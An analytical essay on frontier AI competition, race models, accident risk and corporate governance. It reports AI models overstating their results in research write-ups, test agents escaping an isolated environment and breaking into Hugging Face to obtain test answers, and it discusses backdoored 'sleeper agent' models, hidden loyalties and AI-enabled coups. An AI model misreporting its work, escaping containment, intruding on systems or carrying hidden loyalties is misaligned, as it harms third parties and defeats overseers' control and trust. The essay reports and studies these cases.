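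Epoch AI directly tested the inventive side of research in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are little evidence of an ability to invent.

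This fits with Anthropic's figure that AI completes 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision. A company can hand a lot of programming and analysis to AI while its people still supply the most important ideas. But one invention task is a small sample, and the models in the test were a generation old by the end of the year.

Even a real speed-up would widen the gaps only if it favoured one of the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) raised the concern that companies with the most computing power can run the most AI researchers. It described the gains at that point as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and predicted that this would change within a few years.

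### What widens the gaps and what narrows them

Computing power is the leaders' main advantage. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, so a poorer rival not only trains smaller models but also tests fewer ideas. The best models are also expensive to run. Claude Fable 5.2 cost Artificial Analysis $26.54 per test task, the most of the 73 models it priced. Few companies could afford to run thousands of copies of such a model to do research.

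American export controls keep the most advanced chips from Chinese companies, and their domestic suppliers are behind. In April Epoch AI noted that Chinese developers could still smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud, but thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said it may be widening.

Three things help other companies catch up with the leaders. Researchers change employers and take what they know with them, as some did when they left OpenAI for the French company Mistral. Published results also show others what is possible. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. And a company can train its own model on the answers of a better one, which is usually called *distillation*. Anthropic has accused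 DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude.

Of the three, distillation probably helps the followers most, because it passes on ability more directly. Staff and ideas move in both directions, and the richer companies can copy from open models too. A follower that learned every secret on the day of a release would still need months to train a new model. Epoch AI's essay suggests that distillation may cut the computing power a follower needs several-fold, though the evidence is patchy. Distillation works less well as the copy gets smaller. On a hard science test, DeepSeek's R1 model scored 71.5%, a copy of similar size 62.1% and a very small copy 33.8%. Overall, Epoch AI judges that companies with a tenth of the computing power probably cannot make up the difference.

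A leader could weaken this help by keeping its best system to itself, since competitors cannot distil a model they cannot use. This would hide its lead and make it harder to close. But the leader would also give up sales, which is a strong reason for a company with enormous computing bills not to withhold a model for long.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have huge computing budgets, so when a good idea leaks from one, the others can be using it within months. This may be why the lead passes back and forth among them while their gap over the open models persists.

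### Whether there is a finishing line

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the idea of being first is confused. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test, in July 1945, was an unmistakable event with obvious military consequences. No comparable test exists for AGI. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, some observers called it AGI and others did not, and no abrupt change in the world followed.

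They also argue that whether AI meets a general definition of AGI like OpenAI's, which requires it to outperform people at most economically valuable work, depends partly on how businesses organise that work around the software. New technologies can take decades to spread through an economy, and people may recognise only in hindsight that AGI had arrived. National power would depend much more on how widely a country used the technology than on which laboratory had it first.

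If nobody can say what counts as reaching AGI, "the chance that OpenAI is first" has no definite value, and the rule for weighing a firm's governance is incomplete. Any company rule that takes effect on reaching AGI has the same problem. OpenAI's original contract with Microsoft excluded AGI, so a great deal of money depended on a term with no agreed meaning.

The best reply is that a single winner needs to be ahead when AI begins to accelerate AI research, which can happen gradually and without a clear endpoint. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for this is that each new point of capability must make research about 15% more productive, which does not refer to AGI. The Industrial Revolution has no exact start date either, but Britain was plainly ahead in it and grew powerful as a result.

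This answers the point about definitions but not the point about use. Britain's machines spread to other countries, and Britain's power came from running them in thousands of mills and ships. A company with self-improving software would also have to put it to use, and rivals could be catching up in the meantime. So whether AGI arrives on an identifiable date matters less than whether the technology spreads faster than the leader pulls away.

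### The odds of a single winner

The evidence from 2026 is more informative about who might reach AGI first than about what being first would bring. The top position has been moving among three companies, so it would be hard to justify giving any of them a far better chance than the other two. Someone who cares only about how the winner is governed should therefore care about all three boards today, and should not rule out Chinese developers whose models are less than a year behind.

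No developer's advantage grew steadily from one release to the next, and Anthropic's most striking lead probably lasted months. This is evidence against the idea that one company is already increasing its lead over the rest, so people who expect a single winner have to expect this pattern to change.

But these measurements come from a period when research moved at ordinary speed. Followers have caught up for years, but they might not if the leader's research suddenly ran much faster. The chance of lasting dominance depends mainly on such an acceleration, which has not happened yet, so the 30% used earlier could be far too high or too low and still be consistent with every score published in 2026.

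That chance would rise if one company extended its lead on private tests over several releases in a row, or if a model invented a training method that its developer's researchers had missed. It would also rise if a company started using its best models internally for much longer before selling them. Outsiders could easily miss that change, because the scores they rely on would cover only the older models the company had released.

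## Accidents and competitive pressure among several developers

An AI company's governance matters somewhat even if the company doesn't reach AGI first. If its system escapes its control or helps someone build a weapon, the damage depends on what the system can do, and a system a few months behind the leader's can do nearly as much. The company also affects how careful its competitors are, because they may cut corners to keep up with it.

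### How the risks add up

Suppose several companies each have some chance of causing a disaster over the next few years: *p*₁ for the first, *p*₂ for the second and so on. The world escapes only if every one of them avoids it, so the chance of at least one disaster is

**1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)**

If five companies each have a 2% risk of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If one company gets a board that insists on better testing, and its risk halves to 1%, the total falls by 0.9 percentage points to 8.7%, whether that company is in first place or fifth.

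If only the winner's risk counted and each company were equally likely to win, the chance of disaster would be 2%, and the same reform would lower it by 0.2 percentage points, to 1.8%. These percentages are made up, but for any small risks, the reform lowers the chance of disaster by nearly five times as much when all five companies can cause one.

A company that reaches the leader's level six months later runs a similar risk at that point, though it may benefit from the leader's experience. The danger is therefore not limited to the most advanced system in the world, and the smaller figure is right only if the first company stops the others before they reach that level.

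The formula also assumes that the companies fail independently, which is doubtful. They hire from one another, build similar systems and may rely on the same safety tests. If all five had the same hidden flaw, so that they failed together or not at all, the total risk would be only 2%. Halving one company's risk would then not lower the total, because the other four would still fail.

The truth is probably in between. Suppose half of each company's 2% comes from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes. The total is then 5.9%. A board that eliminates its company's own mistakes lowers the total to 4.9%, a slightly larger reduction than in the independent case. A board that protects its company only from the shared flaw leaves the total at 5.9%, because the flaw still causes an accident at the other companies. Governance at one company therefore helps most against that company's own carelessness,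 and a shared flaw needs a remedy that every developer adopts.

For accidents the world survives, the number of accidents matters as well as the chance of having any. If five companies each have a 2% chance of causing an accident, the average number of accidents is 0.10. Halving one company's risk lowers that average by 0.01, however closely the companies' failures are linked.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

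In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype could hack, in an isolated environment and with some of their usual safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test.

Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf said in a Reuters report carried by Digi.no (2026) that the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents had first tried to leave the test environment around 9 July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit over the incident, alleges that hundreds of agents took part. The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that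 they had tampered with the company's public models and datasets.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring and stopped it. When it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the agents were its own.

Accounts differ on when OpenAI noticed the break-in, though in all of them the victim ended it. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity. Reuters' sources said the company took several days to realise its own agent was responsible, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control of the agent.

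The Hugging Face incident was not the only such case. *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* (Moon, 2026) reported that agents OpenAI was testing had attacked the software service RubyGems in May. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI said in late July that its review had found nothing else as severe.

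The harm was tiny compared with the disasters people worry about, but it came from a company that was not in the lead. OpenAI was a point behind Anthropic in Artificial Analysis' ranking that month. OpenAI also says it never intended to release the prototype. No customer could have avoided this model by switching to a competitor, which is how customers are supposed to keep an AI company in check. People inside OpenAI decided how to test it and how closely to watch it, and those decisions are part of corporate control.

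The incident is weaker evidence that competition makes companies careless. California blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, but no court has yet examined that claim. OpenAI did tighten its controls in response "at the cost of research velocity", which shows that caution can slow a company down.

Having several developers also helped the victim, Hugging Face. It first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the data, so it used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

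### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the classic account of how rivals affect one another's caution. In its mathematical model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

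A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. The team's *enmity*, *e*, ranges from 0, where it doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure exceeds 1, teams choose complete safety. Safety falls as the number of teams (*n*) or the enmity between them (*e*) increases. It rises with *μ*, because a higher *μ* makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners.

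Armstrong and colleagues solve two other cases, one where each team knows only its own capability and one where everybody knows everybody's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
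| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The risks are so high because, at *μ* = 1, dropping all precautions gives a team an advantage as large as the gap between the best and worst possible teams. The direction in which each factor moves the risk matters more than the estimated level of risk. Risk is always lowest when teams don't know how they compare with their rivals, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to reduce its precautions.

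Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. The one exception is when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field. At *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

A losing company's governance matters most clearly when everyone knows all the capabilities. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8 and the runner-up's is 0.5, a gap of 0.3. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by lowering its own safety to just below *s* − 0.3. Winning that way is worth *s* − 0.3 to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is no higher than 0.3/*e*, which is the highest safety the leader can choose and still win.

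With *e* = 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the runner-up's enmity were 0.5, the leader could maintain 0.6, and the chance would fall to 40%, provided no third team was close enough to replace the runner-up as the threat. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but this calculation depends on the runner-up's. Lowering it nearly halves the risk, even though the runner-up never builds the system and the leader's rules stay the same.

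OpenAI's Charter commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping that rival instead. A company that would do this has, in the model's terms, no enmity towards the rival, which could then take every precaution. So the governance of the losing companies matters too, even if only one company can win.

### Racing for less than world domination

In the 2013 model, the first AI is transformative and the race ends when someone builds it. Narayanan and Kapoor see no such finish line, and neither do Arbel and Tokson (2026) in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Arbel and Tokson add that AI products show few of the network effects that would let the first mover keep a market. They also think talk of a race can start one and gives companies a "convenient alibi" for neglecting safety.

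Later models suggest that companies would race for much less than lasting dominance. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three companies competing for commercial leadership. A one-year head start over two evenly matched rivals raises a company's chance of winning from a third to only 55%. A catastrophe at any one company would destroy what all three have at stake, but each company considers only its own loss.

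Gan fits the model to a scenario in which three companies race through a critical stage of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule held all three to the pace that was best for them as a group, the stage would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%. With no such rule but also no prize for speed, the risk would be 12%. The 75% is a judgment Gan took from the scenario. If the risk when racing is 25% instead, the rule makes a smaller difference, lowering it to 4%.

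The size of the prize still affects the risk. In Gan's main scenario, the risk would be 49% instead of 75% if a head start counted for half as much. Someone who doubts that there will be a single winner should therefore expect competition to be less reckless, but still reckless to some degree.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models AI competition as a race with no finish line. Two firms earn profits continuously, and each earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the better AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm can see what the other is doing and can change its speed at any time.

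When the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome among those that depend on the firms' current positions. When it is high, always racing is no longer stable, but waiting for safety to catch up is. In between, both are stable, so the outcome can depend on what each firm expects the other to do. A firm whose leaders have credibly committed to waiting could then lead the other to wait too.

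Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Information is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model because teams choose their precautions once, so knowing that a rival is close only tempts them to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other and can also respond to cheating, which makes it less attractive. AI companies make decisions every month, so their model is the better guide on this point, and a board that discloses what its company has built may make it easier for rivals to hold back.

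Sharing the winner's profits would also reduce the pressure. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the 2013 model by having every company promise to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner gives away a fraction *τ*, and rivals' dislike of where the money goes is *d* on the same scale as enmity, their effective enmity is multiplied by (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*). With *τ* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.2, this factor is 0.56. The leader in the earlier example could then choose a safety level of 0.54 instead of 0.3.

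OpenAI's profit cap resembled such a promise, although it bound only OpenAI. Bova and colleagues find that companies gain most from the clause when competition is most dangerous. If so, the arrival of many rivals is a reason to extend a similar cap to all of them, although Altman gave it as a reason for dropping OpenAI's.

### How people and companies respond to rivals

There is little direct evidence on whether real people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers played a simple race. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more, but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

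The researchers had expected players to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. Players' general taste for risk did not predict their choices either. In data from 338 people, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, so the results need to be replicated, and volunteers playing for small sums are a poor guide to how a company's board would act. Still, the results fit the idea that both caution and carelessness spread between competitors.

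A company also has to believe that its own choice makes a difference. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the harm from a catastrophe does not affect each competitor's decision, because everyone suffers it whoever wins. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a certain number of firms, companies keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago News in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that if a rival's disaster would ruin them anyway, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

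This might explain why the heads of AI companies ask for rules that would slow them all down, since a common rule would spare each company the fear of losing ground. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and Altman and others soon voiced support. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, was sceptical. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

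Later that month six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. The accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan calculates that even if every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%, because they would also race faster.

All these models treat safety mainly as something that slows a company down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2013 model, suggested that teams may need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world at all. An AI that ignores its instructions is a bad product, so companies have commercial reasons to fix many faults. They face the most pressure to skimp on precautions that customers never notice, such as containing a prototype during a test.

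The models also differ on who is harmed by a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that it harms every team equally, while *To regulate or not* (2019) assigns the risk to the careless developer alone. In the Hugging Face case, much of the harm fell on an outsider. A company has less reason to be careful in that situation than under either assumption, unless a court makes it pay for the harm.

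### When reforming one company changes little

Griffin (2025), in *Who should control AI?*, thinks that with dozens of competitors in the market, it "simply won't matter" if OpenAI's AI is safe and the rest of the world's is not. In the five-company example, most of the danger does indeed remain after one company's reform: 8.7 points out of 9.6. But the danger left over from other companies takes away little of the reform's value, which is

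**gain = cut in the company's own risk × chance that all the others avoid disaster**

With four other companies at 2% risk each, the chance that none of them causes a disaster is 92%, so cutting one company's risk by one point lowers the total risk by 0.92 points. With nineteen others, that chance is 68%, and the same cut lowers the total risk by 0.68 points. This is only about a fiftieth of the total risk, but the reduction is still about three-quarters as large as with four others.

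Griffin's objection holds if the other companies are so dangerous that disaster is likely anyway. If each of the four others had a 50% chance of causing a disaster, cutting the reformed company's risk by one point would lower the overall risk by only about 0.06 points. The objection also holds if the danger comes mostly from a flaw the companies share, or if the reformed company already posed little risk.

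How rivals react could matter more than any of this. Suppose one of the five companies halves its risk, but the other four become slightly more reckless, and each one's risk rises from 2% to 2.25%. The total risk returns to 9.6%, which cancels the benefit of the reform. If the other four instead become slightly more careful, and each one's risk falls to 1.75%, the total falls to 7.8%, twice the reduction the reform would have achieved alone.

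Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down when one company credibly commits to caution. Gan finds that when one company slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize for leadership is large compared with what each company is worth without it, but speed up if the prize is small. In Gan's main scenario, one company slowing to the pace that is best for all three together lowers the risk from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve. On Gan's figures, about 14 of those 18 percentage points come from the company itself creating less danger, and only about 4 from its rivals slowing down.

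*Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that when one state races, its opponent becomes more likely to race too, so it is wrong to assume that racing is the best choice whatever the opponent does. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies may even hold back a product to learn from a rival's experience. But they also find that premature releases become more likely as companies' technologies grow more alike. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have similar abilities and quickly adopt one another's ideas, so they are probably the developers least likely to follow a rival's restraint, even though restraint would do the most good among them.

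## What a firm's leaders can do with advanced AI without beating their rivals

OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face, but a company's leaders could deliberately use such agents to break into systems. Some ways of gaining power with advanced AI would work even if several competitors had equally good AI.

### AI-enabled coups

Anyone who tries to seize a country needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the ministries running, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed within days, partly because Soviet forces would not storm the Russian parliament. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for Forethought, argues that AI able to do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this safeguard by letting a very small group manage without human supporters. The report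 considers AI that openly obeys a few people, AI with hidden loyalties, and powerful AI that only a few people can use.

A head of government could openly replace soldiers or civil servants with AI systems that obey the leader even when the law forbids it. The AI has to be good enough to do those jobs, and someone has to decide that it will obey a person over the law. The supplier doesn't need a lead over other firms or the state, because the head of government already commands the state and can buy the systems from any company willing to sell. An AI company's leaders matter as suppliers because they decide whether their models will refuse unlawful orders, although one company's refusal achieves little if a competitor sells a model that obeys.

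A company's leaders, or a few employees with enough access, could train a model to have a hidden loyalty, so that it appears to serve its customers but secretly works for whoever trained it. They would have to hide this from colleagues, the model would have to pass its customers' tests, and armed forces or ministries would have to adopt it widely. The company would not need better AI than its rivals or the state, as long as its product was good enough to win contracts and the state's inspectors missed the loyalty.

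Customers might well miss a hidden aim or flaw that a company's leaders had trained into its AI. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and it failed. Customers may therefore depend on a company's leaders to give inspectors fuller access, which leaders with something to hide would have a strong reason to refuse.

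Exclusive access means that a few people can use AI for hacking, weapons design or political strategy at a level nobody else can match. This requires a lead over the state, or at least over the parts of it that would resist. It usually also requires a lead over other firms, because a government under attack could defend itself with a rival's AI.

| Route | Lead over other firms? | Lead over the state? |
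|---|---|---|
| AI that openly obeys a few people | No | No, its users already command the state |
| Hidden loyalties | No, only a competitive product | No, but inspectors must miss the loyalty |
| Exclusive access | Usually | Yes |

A company's staff normally have exclusive access to each new model for a while, and its leaders decide who gets it next. Anthropic chose which organisations received Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In September, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get the model's strongest abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Both decisions were sensible precautions, but they also determined who would have a dangerous ability, even though neither company was far ahead of the other.

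A few months of exclusive access to today's AI would probably not be enough to take over a country, because today's AI cannot staff an army or run a ministry. Davidson and colleagues write about systems that do not exist yet, and they cannot measure how likely anyone is to misuse them. But openly obedient AI and AI with hidden loyalties would be dangerous even if no company had beaten its rivals.

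### Customers, revenue and political money

A company can also gain influence slowly and legally. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Korinek and Vipra explain why the market for leading AI models may end up with few sellers. Training a model costs a lot up front, while serving each additional customer costs relatively little, so the company with the most customers can spread its training cost the furthest. The same model can also serve many industries. Korinek and Vipra found fierce competition among the leading developers, but they worried that one company might later come to dominate the market, or that firms owning other parts of the supply chain, such as cloud services, would use them to favour their own models.

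Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Economists measure concentration by squaring each seller's percentage share and adding the results:

**40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770**

The remaining sellers can add at most 144 to this. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Yet OpenAI's share had been 50% two years earlier, so being the largest seller in a concentrated market did not stop it from losing share.

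Businesses change AI suppliers less often than the shifts in market share suggest. In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, only 11% had done so in the past year. Shares can shift even when few customers switch, because in a fast-growing market most of the spending is new. By the companies' own figures, OpenAI's sales were running at more than $20 billion a year at the start of 2026 and Anthropic's at about $14 billion, and both have grown quickly since. If growth slows, customers' reluctance to switch will give suppliers more power over prices and terms.

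Some of the money goes into politics. Leading the Future, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on US elections, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours stricter regulation. So rivals check each other in politics when they want different laws, although here one side started with about six times as much money.

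These sums are small compared with what the companies are worth. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI is seeking, 1% of its shares would be worth $12.5 billion, a hundred times what Leading the Future raised that year. A company doesn't have to be first to AGI to have that much money, and several companies could have it at once. Better corporate governance would restrain only part of the spending. Brockman gave his own money, and a board has little say over how its executives spend their personal wealth.

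*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without anyone seizing it. Institutions have a reason to look after people because they need them: governments need citizens' taxes, labour and, in wartime, military service, and companies need workers and customers. As AI does more of the work, institutions need people less, and a state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has more reason to listen to them than to its voters. The effects reinforce one another because economic power can change the law, which then shapes the economy.

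If anything, competition makes this worse, since a company or country that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose out to one that doesn't. Voters could respond by taxing AI profits and protecting their own rights, but they would have to do it while governments still depended on them. This argument gives reason to think that who holds power and wealth can matter enormously even when nobody has won the race to AGI. It gives much less reason to think that companies' boards matter, because if the pressure comes from the whole market, one cautious board can do little except lose business.

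### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. They later fell out over what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use the model for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for "all lawful purposes", according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the government rejected any restrictions.

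Anthropic refused to give way. On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and a formal determination followed on 3 March. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. But in court the Justice Department said contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon (*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

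Hegseth had based Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk on two laws, which sent the case to two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on the first law, finding "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one.

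That law, passed in 2018, covers the risk that someone will sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny, disrupt or manipulate its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress had meant hostile states and other bad actors, but the majority held that no bad motive was needed. It read "manipulate" as skilfully operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority as looking at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The majority also took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

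Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law was about deliberate subversion through deception, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She pointed out that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce contract terms that the Pentagon considers too restrictive. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, shares her worry. But the majority's concern has some basis, because a supplier that can change or restrict a model can do so at a bad moment, and an army can hardly accept that from a company it doesn't trust. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called such a model "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

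Anthropic's leaders decided what the company would refuse to sell, though its directors could have overruled them. The Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic and punished it, but neither the Pentagon nor the courts made the company drop its limits. Congress could settle the matter for every supplier by writing such limits into law or forbidding suppliers to impose them. For now, the courts make the final decision on the punishment. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

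Anthropic says the punishment has cost it billions of dollars in business. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation and described the risk as "relatively contained" financial harm to one company. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it.

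But the Pentagon had other suppliers. On the night of 27 February, Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to provide its models for the military's classified network. He said the Pentagon accepted similar principles on surveillance and weapons, although OpenAI's contract allowed use for all lawful purposes. Competition stopped a private company from dictating terms to an elected government, but it also meant that a government looking for a less restrictive supplier could find one within hours. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

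Google's best model led the Artificial Analysis ranking in February, ahead of Anthropic's. Anthropic was in second or third place, yet its decisions mattered enough to the president and the defence secretary that they tried to cut it off from the federal government. This is evidence against the idea that only the winner's governance matters. It better supports the idea that governments remain stronger than any laboratory, since Anthropic kept its principles but could not stop the state from buying from other companies.

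### The cryptography findings

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how to handle knowledge that could help attackers. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that the weaknesses were flaws in the underlying mathematics and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

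Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and a new way to attack a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither finding affected systems in use. The December findings concerned cryptography that people rely on, so publishing the details before people could replace it would have helped thieves and spies.

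The companies consulted closely with the US government on the decision, including on "what to disclose and when". Press reports said the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government communications, had asked for a pause in the research. The agency disputed these reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The joint statement announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses.

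It's less clear who could have overruled the companies. The September White House accord also covers board oversight, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, but it is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cited the accord when he called on the companies to act responsibly, but this reminder of their promise had no legal force. The government could have used other powers to put heavy pressure on the companies, as Anthropic knew from experience. Each company's board could have insisted on more disclosure or less.

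Another laboratory could find the same weaknesses and publish them, even if Anthropic and OpenAI want to keep them secret. Competition therefore limits how long a company can keep a discovery to itself. That limit has a drawback here, because the public is safer if the weaknesses stay secret until the vulnerable systems are gone. The two companies plan to finish replacing their own vulnerable systems in the first half of 2027.

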